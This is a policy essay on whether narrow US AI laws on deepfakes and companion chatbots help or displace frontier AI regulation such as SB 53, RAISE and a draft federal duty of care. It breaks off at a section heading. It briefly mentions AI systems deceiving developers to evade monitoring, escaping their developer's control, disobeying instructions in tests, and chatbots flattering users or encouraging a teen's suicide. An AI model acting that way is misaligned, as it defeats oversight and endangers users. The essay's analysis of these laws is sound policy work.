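# Harm-specific AI laws: a stepping stone to frontier regulation, or a substitute for it?

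## Two kinds of AI law and the question between them

Harm-specific AI laws, or narrow laws, each target one harm or one group of victims. Typical subjects are sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely depict a real person) and companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user and may endanger children. Frontier regulation sets rules for the developers of the most capable AI models, mainly to address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. American states have passed many narrow laws but very little frontier regulation. People who want frontier regulation disagree about whether the narrow laws bring it closer.

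Many more states have laws on specific AI harms than on frontier AI. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 – Present*. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September, most of which take effect in 2027. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws in the first half of the year, 14 of them on companion chatbots. (The two chatbot counts differ, probably because Babwah Brennen includes "similar laws".) Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier laws, which are the subject of *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute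 (AEI), a think tank.

### A deepfake removal law and a frontier law

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is a good example of a harm-specific law. One part makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online, subject to conditions about consent, harm and intent. The Act treats a "digital forgery" much like a real photograph if a reasonable person could not tell the two apart. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The other part applies to platforms, meaning websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what their users post. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

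The picture triggers this law, regardless of which model produced it, how large that model was, or whether AI was used at all, because the definition of a forgery also covers images made by any other "technological means". The company that built the image generator has no duties under the Act unless it also publishes or hosts the pictures.

Companion chatbot laws apply to a type of product and often focus on a type of user. Tobey and colleagues find four common themes in the twelve state laws: disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, protocols for users in crisis, and bans on misrepresentations about licensed professional services.

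California's SB 53 covers AI developers based on the models they train, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the nation's first frontier safety legislation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If that developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

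The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow in its own way. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
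- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would fall outside this definition, and so would ten thousand sexual deepfakes. The same company can be subject to both kinds of law, but the harms they address barely overlap.

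SB 53's central requirement is that large frontier developers publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers largely decide how strict to be, but they must comply with the framework they publish, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore constrains a developer that wrote a strict framework much more than one that wrote a lenient one.

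SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger.

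New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same compute and revenue triggers as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. The two laws differ mostly in administration. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the Act, and large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with it every two years and pay its running costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and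 only the Attorney General can sue over a violation.

### Stepping stone, substitute or neither

A narrow law is a stepping stone if it makes later frontier regulation more likely or better. The argument that narrow laws do this starts with the popularity of protecting children. *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites polling in which 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector. Children's safety can therefore move a legislature to act when weapons and loss of control cannot. A serious attempt to protect children may also require regulating how developers work internally, such as by making them test models before release. Once a state requires tests and employs people who can interpret the results, adding a test for help with weapons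 is a much smaller step than creating a testing system from nothing.

The closest real example is a failed bill, California's LEAD for Kids Act, which in its original form would have required model developers to put their products through a safety audit. Legislators weakened the bill, and Newsom then vetoed it. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, told Transformer that AI products should be tested as car seats are. The same article quotes the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone on the choice between regulating harms and regulating the process by which companies build products. A law that regulates process contains requirements that a frontier law could extend. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule offers very little to extend, so if the Act helps frontier regulation at all, it must do so through politics or the experience of enforcing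 it.

A substitute is a narrow law that makes later frontier regulation less likely, or weaker. The main premise behind this concern is that political attention is scarce. Legislators act on AI when voters press them to. On this view, a popular law about children lets legislators say they have acted, which reduces the pressure and uses up the public's one good opportunity, while leaving companies with a rule they can tolerate. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, warns of a narrow child safety policy that "captures the political momentum", and argues that such a policy would probably fail to protect children too. Legislatures have tried for years to keep children off social media, pornography and gambling sites, but children get around the age checks by lying about their age or changing accounts.

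The two halves of that argument may not support the same conclusion. A child safety law that visibly fails might make voters angrier and more willing to support a broader law. The claim that narrow laws substitute for broader ones is strongest when a narrow law appears to work, whether or not it does.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, raised a different worry with Transformer, that separate laws for separate risks could become a patchwork. He would prefer federal requirements for transparency and auditing, with risks to children handled inside that larger framework. On this view, a frontier law might still pass, but the other rules around it would make it less effective.

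Much of the dispute is about whether a new law uses up political attention or builds it. Narrow laws may also do neither, in which case the two kinds of law are independent. The documented origins of SB 53 give this some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the bill to an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening a working group on frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the compute threshold in most state frontier bills to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. None of the sixteen findings that open SB 53 mentions children or deepfakes. This evidence is modest, because a narrow law could change how legislators vote without changing the text they vote on.

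### The counterfactual test

To call a narrow law a stepping stone or a substitute is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. For a given legislature and a given period, the quantity of interest is:

Effect = P(frontier law if the narrow law passes) − P(frontier law if the same narrow law fails)

A positive number means that the narrow law is a stepping stone, a negative number means that it is a substitute, and zero means that the two laws are independent. Nobody observes both terms for the same legislature, because it either passes the narrow law or doesn't. Comparing places that passed a narrow law with places that didn't can be badly misleading if something else causes both the narrow law and the frontier law.

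Here is an invented example. Imagine 200 legislatures. In 100 of them the public is alarmed about AI, and in the other 100 it is calm. An alarmed legislature has an 80% chance of passing a narrow law and a 40% chance of passing a frontier law. A calm one has a 20% chance of passing a narrow law and a 5% chance of passing a frontier law. Within each group the two laws have nothing to do with each other. On average the results look like this:

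| Invented legislatures | Passed a narrow law | Of these, also passed a frontier law | Passed no narrow law | Of these, passed a frontier law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed (100) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Calm (100) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |

The top two rows show that a narrow law has no effect on the chance of a frontier law. The two kinds of law appear together because alarm produces both, so someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that a narrow law nearly triples the chance of a frontier law.

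The simple comparison can even make a narrow law look helpful when it makes a frontier law less likely. Suppose that in alarmed legislatures a narrow law relieves some of the pressure and cuts the chance of a frontier law from 40% to 30%. Then 24 of the 80 alarmed legislatures with a narrow law also pass a frontier law, and the bottom row becomes 25% with a narrow law against 12% without one.

Alarm of this general kind clearly exists. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Semafor that children's safety is "the lens in which many people process AI generally". If he is right, the same worried voters may support both kinds of bill.

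A common cause can also make one kind of law more likely and the other less likely. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that listed child safety among the categories the federal government should leave alone. Babwah Brennen thinks this sort of federal pressure may have helped shift states toward child safety, but notes that the topic would have drawn attention anyway. If the order encouraged chatbot laws and discouraged frontier laws, states would have passed many chatbot laws and few frontier laws. Chatbot laws would then look like substitutes for frontier laws even if they had displaced none.

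The American record offers few chances for the obvious remedy, which is to compare legislatures that were alike before the narrow law passed. Because 46 states have sexual deepfake laws, only four remain for comparison. Only three of the fifty states have frontier laws, so even if deepfake laws had no effect, we would expect about 0.25 frontier laws among those four states, and we would learn almost nothing from finding none.

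### Channels, time and strength

A single narrow law can also help frontier regulation in one way and hurt it in another, so its net effect is what matters. It might give courts a legal doctrine to extend, or give regulators skills they lacked. It might satisfy the public, take up legislative time or change what companies lobby for. It might become a bargaining chip when Congress considers whether federal law should displace state law (preemption), or become part of a combined bill on present harms and catastrophic risk.

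The answer can also depend on the time period considered. Suppose a committee spends a whole session on a chatbot bill, and a frontier bill dies before the committee reaches it. Over that year, the chatbot law is a substitute for frontier regulation. But if the state then hires staff to enforce the chatbot law, and five years later those staff make a frontier law practical, the chatbot law is a stepping stone over the longer period. Which period matters depends on how soon one expects dangerous models to arrive.

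CSIS finds that the most demanding state frontier bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. SB 53 does none of this. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection from RAISE. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the final version also covers a narrower group of large frontier developers because it defines them by revenue instead of compute. Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower protections. Illinois, by contrast, kept a requirement for yearly outside audits.

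So counting frontier laws can be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrow law raises the chance of a frontier law from 20% to 30%, but the frontier law gives only 60% of the protection of a full-strength one. Expected protection then falls from 0.20 to 0.18 of a full-strength law, even though a frontier law is more likely. But the existing weak laws are not evidence that this happened. CSIS attributes the loss of outside evaluation from SB 53 and RAISE to industry opposition, which might have had the same result if no state had passed a deepfake or chatbot law.

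## Whether a duty of care owed to children can be extended to catastrophic risk

The legal case for narrow laws as stepping stones rests mostly on the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. If legislators and judges accept that a platform owes this duty to the children who use it, they may find it easier to accept that the developer of a powerful model owes it to everyone the model could harm. Some parts of the duty would be much easier to extend than others.

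### The duty in negligence and in statute

The idea comes from the law of negligence. A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind that the law compensates. American courts sometimes express breach as a formula, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. It is negligent to skip a precaution if:

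B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss (strictly, the amount by which the precaution would lower that probability).

A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and have a regulator enforce it. The regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, and usually doesn't have to prove that the company caused any particular injury.

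The best-known American attempt is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which senators have introduced in several versions since 2022. In the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the duty falls on online platforms, video games, messaging apps and streaming services that people under 17 use or are reasonably likely to use. These companies owe it to those minors, and it covers design features such as infinite scrolling, push alerts and filters that alter a user's appearance. When a company creates such a feature, it must take reasonable care to prevent and mitigate these harms:

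- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior;
- diagnosable depression and anxiety related to compulsive use;
- compulsive use itself;
- physical violence, or harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol;
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

KOSA's duty of care applies only where a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it. Showing that a feature contributes to harm is easier than meeting the usual causal test in negligence, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. KOSA doesn't define reasonable care, although it separately requires specific safeguards, such as giving minors the most protective settings by default. To protect free speech,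 it doesn't require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for something, and it bars the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is more explicit about process than the proposed US Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). If children are likely to use a search engine or a service that hosts users' posts, the provider must assess the risks to them. It must repeat the assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation, keep written records, and take measures proportionate to the assessment's findings and to its own size and capacity. The Act defines the harms as types of content, and its strictest category covers pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The communications regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and the law treats a company that follows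 the relevant code as having met its duty. Companies can therefore look up much of what the duty requires, whereas under KOSA they would have to infer more of it from guidance and enforcement.

### The 2026 fight over KOSA's duty

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a package of children's bills, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The package's version of KOSA has no duty of care and would instead require platforms to maintain and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a shorter list of harms. In a voice vote on August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care. The committee advanced three bills on children and AI at the same session, according to its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

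The two versions differ in which harms they cover as well as in the standard they set. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a comparison by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, shows that the House list leaves out eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. These are mostly harms that a product may do to its own user. The House kept threats, sexual exploitation, drug sales and financial deception, which are mostly things that other people do through the platform. (The House bill does address compulsive use elsewhere, by requiring controls that limit the features that encourage it.)

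Catastrophic risks can be divided in a similar way. A terrorist who uses a model to develop a pathogen is like a predator who uses a messaging app, while with a model that evades its developer's control, the product itself does the harm. If House members are reluctant to hold companies responsible for what their products do on their own, it may be harder to pass laws on loss of control than on misuse.

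Supporters consider the duty the core of the bill. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor, said that "KOSA without a duty of care isn't KOSA" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*). Industry prefers the House bill. An industry source in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) said that companies are more used to a "reasonable" standard and that the duty of care is less tested. That is odd on its face, because reasonable care is one of the oldest standards in tort law. The think tank American Action Forum's *KOSA Updates Seek to Address Critics Concerns* objected to an earlier draft partly because "reasonable care" was closer to traditional negligence than the wording it replaced. However, the standard is untested when applied to features like infinite scrolling and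 harms like anxiety.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that the House bill would let social media companies win dismissal of lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. This looks overstated. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says the bill expressly preserves state tort and product liability law, and state laws that protect minors more strongly. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the House compromise, told colleagues that states could still pass their own duties of care. A company might still tell a jury that it had done everything Congress asked.

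The duty has unusually broad Senate support for a contested idea. Roll Call counted 76 co-sponsors for the Senate bill in June. But Congress had not enacted the bill when the Senate's talks on frontier AI became public in September, so there was no federal duty to children to extend and no case law under one.

### What a frontier law could take from a child safety law

Danny Weiss compares AI products to car seats to argue for testing before release. If the child goes through the car window in the test, he told Transformer, "you can't use that car seat". He thinks developers should look for any harm their product might do, and that this habit would also help reduce the risks of weapons and loss of control. Sonia Livingstone prefers rules on process because they can cover risks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of harms covers a new one only after someone adds it. She also points out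 that chatbots flatter and manipulate adults too, so safer design for children would benefit everyone.

The car seat comparison only partly applies to catastrophic risk. To meet the American standard, a manufacturer puts a dummy in the seat, simulates a frontal crash at about 30 miles per hour, and measures the forces on the dummy and how far its head moves. Everyone agrees on what failure looks like, and decades of crashes show how the test relates to real injuries. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a pandemic. Testers instead check whether a model can help with particular steps toward a weapon, or whether it disobeys instructions in a simulated office, and then argue about what the results imply. A state that had learned to test chatbots for encouraging self-harm would know how to get access to models, write test protocols and handle disputes with developers, but it would still need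 different experts to write the questions and interpret the answers.

Foreseeability carries over fairly well to catastrophic risk, since a company whose safety framework discusses biological weapons can hardly claim in court that it didn't foresee the risk. But a duty that depends on what a company could foresee may also penalize the companies that test most thoroughly. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability test and gets a worrying result has created evidence against itself, while one that never ran the test can plead ignorance. KOSA partly avoids this by judging foreseeability by the standard of a reasonable person. The UK approach solves more of the problem because it requires companies to assess the risk and keep a record of the assessment.

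A law can require audits without imposing a duty of care. The House bill, which lacks the duty, would require each platform to have an independent audit within 18 months of enactment and every year thereafter. The Congressional Research Service says the results would go to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days, and part of them to the public within 45. The auditors would examine how likely minors are to use the platform, what safeguards it offers and how it handles reports of harm. Almost none of this is relevant to frontier models, but the rules on who pays an auditor, what the auditor may see and when the public learns the results would be. For auditing, the weaker House bill may offer frontier regulation as much as a duty of care without audits would.

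### The Senate draft and SB 1047

In September 2026, Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Under the reported bill, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

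Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had published a text of the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

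The senators could have taken the duty from KOSA, since three of those negotiating the frontier draft had links to that bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was an original cosponsor of KOSA, and FastDemocracy's *Kids Online Safety Act*, a bill tracker, lists Amy Klobuchar as a cosponsor too. Ted Cruz's committee had approved KOSA five weeks before the first Reuters story.

But no available source says that the frontier duty came from KOSA. Neither of Rozen's reports mentions KOSA, and the pressures they describe are AI agents hacking outside systems and researchers resigning with public warnings. Cruz said that the frontier bill was about biological and nuclear threats. The draft's most distinctive powers, to block a release and to send in government testers, have no counterpart in KOSA's duty. The evidence supports a resemblance between the two duties. Evidence of borrowing would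 be a draft with KOSA's wording, or a negotiator saying that the children's bill had made the idea acceptable.

SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, is an earlier example of such a duty applied to frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through means such as weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

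An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety from developers. Legislators changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, which moved the bill toward ordinary negligence. They also gave courts factors to consider: how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. KOSA's duty section has no comparable list.

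| | KOSA, Senate version | SB 1047 | September 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the duty | Platforms, games, messaging and streaming services that minors are likely to use | Developers of models above a compute and cost threshold | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | Listed harms to minors | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Catastrophic risks |
| What must be reasonable | Care in designing features | Care in adding safeguards | Steps to prevent harm, with no published definition |
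| Main enforcer | Federal Trade Commission | California's Attorney General | Commerce secretary |

KOSA and SB 1047 both take their central phrase from negligence law, and the Senate draft may well do the same. This shared source makes them look related even if none of the drafters copied one another. It also weakens the stepping-stone claim, because a legislator who wants a duty of care for frontier developers can take one from tort law or SB 1047 without relying on a child safety law.

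### Where the extension may fail

Negligence law depends on past cases. Judges know roughly what a reasonable driver does because they have seen so many crashes. They have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and custom among developers is an imperfect guide. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios for that purpose, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer with its rivals without treating the comparison as conclusive.

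The Hand formula is not much help here either. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a precaution that lowers its probability by one in 1,000 is worth up to $1 billion, while one that lowers it by one in 100,000 is worth only up to $10 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have no good way to choose between their estimates. Child safety cases would teach courts little about how much a precaution reduces the probability of catastrophe, although they might make judges more comfortable evaluating tests and safeguards.

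The damage may also exceed anything the company could pay. Suppose the developer in this example has $100 billion in assets. Bankruptcy limits what it can lose, so a precaution that cuts the risk by one in 1,000 is worth only $100 million to its shareholders, a tenth of its value to society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing it with punitive damages in smaller cases where a catastrophe could have happened but didn't. Mandatory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers will cover. The problem rarely arises in lawsuits over children, because a social media company that harms a teenager can usually pay the damages.

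KOSA protects a defined group of people who use the company's product. The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who had never used the model, and courts worry about liability to an unlimited class. If a cyberattack shut down a power grid, many businesses would lose money without suffering physical damage, and American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses.

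Causation would be harder to prove too. An attacker may use several models, some textbooks and an experienced accomplice, and investigators may never learn which of them made the attack possible. To help with this, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. The attacker's crime might also break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the victims' injuries, unless a court thought the developer should have foreseen the crime.

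A statutory duty avoids much of this. If the commerce secretary can demand proof of reasonable steps before release, the government doesn't need a victim, a bankruptcy court or a theory of causation, though it still needs to know what "reasonable" means. A duty that might work for catastrophic risk is therefore closer to licensing or inspection than to a lawsuit, and the Senate draft moves in that direction. Congress seemed to be treating the two approaches separately in October 2026. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Cantwell released a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

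### What the chatbot death suits have decided

Lawsuits can develop a duty of care without a new statute, and parents have brought several against chatbot companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the claims for negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although the company could raise its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

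Conway's ruling decided only whether the claims could go forward, and it doesn't bind other courts. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling's reasoning.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is more closely connected to frontier models. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. They brought claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and alleged that OpenAI had limited safety testing of GPT-4o to a week to beat a competitor. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product and got around its safeguards. By the end of 2025, the court had not ruled on whether ChatGPT was a product or whether its output was protected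 speech.

If a court decided that rushed testing breached a duty to Adam Raine, lawyers could cite the decision in a case about a cyberattack. This is probably the most direct way a child's injury could legally affect how frontier developers work, and it requires no child safety law. Lawsuits over suicide also raise a causation problem that would arise in cases of catastrophic misuse. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which can end the defendant's liability, and they often treat a third party's crime the same way. A ruling that a chatbot company should have foreseen a user's suicide would weaken the argument that only the user is responsible, but it would not settle what a developer should have foreseen about a skilled terrorist who hid their purpose.

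### When a narrow law loses in court

A child safety law can also do damage if a court strikes it down on grounds that apply to other laws. Critics are already preparing the free-speech case against KOSA. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that even the softer House bill violates the First Amendment because it treats legal speech as harmful.

The effect on later laws depends on the grounds for the decision. The Congressional Research Service explains that rules that target particular content can trigger strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Rules that affect speech regardless of its content may get intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. Some courts have held that certain limits on design features don't restrict speech at all, so the government needs only a rational basis for them. Disclosure rules can fall under several tests, the most lenient of which covers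 "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own goods or services.

That last category matters a great deal for frontier laws because they mostly require developers to publish information. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that part of a state law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required online companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce it. The court said this forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act as censors for the state. SB 53 also makes companies write about risk. California can argue that these reports concern physical danger, such as whether a model helps people make nerve gas, and have little to do with opinions about content. A developer could reply that the model's help consists of text,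 and that experts disagree about the danger.

A court loss over a child-protection law can constrain later laws. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 partly to keep indecent material away from children online. The Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and gave online speech the strongest level of constitutional protection, which later internet laws have had to deal with.

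Court victories for child safety laws may help frontier laws less than defeats hurt them. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages, but it relied on the rule that states may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them. A frontier law can't use that rule. Other wins may also depend on something specific to children, while a loss may rest on a general principle about speech or software that could apply to frontier laws too.

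Litigation over child safety laws could also help frontier laws, if an appeals court upheld one on the ground that regulating a product's design is regulating conduct. Developers could bring the same free-speech challenge against a frontier law even if no child safety law existed. The risk of a damaging precedent is greatest when a legislature passes a carelessly written narrow law first, because judges may then apply the ruling against it to a better law.

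## Companion chatbot laws and what they require of general-purpose models

Companion chatbot laws may matter more to frontier regulation than deepfake laws, because many of them cover general-purpose models. An assistant like ChatGPT can help with homework, write software and act as a confidant, so its developer may have to comply with both a companion chatbot law and a frontier law. Companion chatbot laws also regulate what a model may say to a user, which frontier laws mostly do not regulate.

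New York adopted rules for companion chatbots before California did. They were part of the state budget, which became law on May 9, 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), they took effect on November 5, 2025, eight weeks before California's. California still often gets the credit for the first such law, and the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) calls SB 243 the nation's first statute on companion chatbots. China restricted what general-purpose models may say before either state did. Its interim rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, ban several categories of content.

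New York's 2025 law (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025) requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal or self-harming statements and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours in a long one. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day. SB 243 is similar but adds rules for minors and a right for injured users to sue.

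### California's SB 243

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics like self-harm, and voice-activated speakers that don't form relationships. A general-purpose assistant that people also confide in probably doesn't qualify for any of these exemptions.

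If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must disclose that it is not. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These rules protect adults as well as children. The operator has to publish details of the protocol and measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods," a term the statute doesn't define.

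SB 243 gives operators three further duties toward users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that doesn't know a user's age has none of these duties toward that user, and the law doesn't require it to find out. It only has to warn all users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

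From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, on their protocols and on how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because a company could report many referrals if its users are in distress or if its detection system is oversensitive. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. An early draft on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex would also have required regular third-party audits, but the final law does not.

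### The veto of AB 1064

California legislators considered a much stricter bill in the same session. AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, originally would have created a state board to classify AI products for children by risk and required developers to get independent safety audits of the riskier ones. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later removed these provisions and limited the bill to companion chatbots. Supporters attributed the change to the state's budget problems, though the amendments also dropped provisions that opponents disliked.

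The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the narrowed bill. No operator could have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of any of these behaviors:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
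- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards.

This standard is very hard for a language model to meet, because a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that the model is incapable of them, especially when a user is trying to provoke one. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that developers of general-purpose models could comply only by excluding minors. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for essentially this reason, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He cited SB 243, which he had just signed, and promised to work on another bill the following year.

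The veto gives some support to both sides of the wider dispute. SB 243 let Newsom reject the stronger bill while pointing to action he had already taken, as the substitute theory would predict. But he also committed to a successor bill, and he signed one eleven months later.

### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

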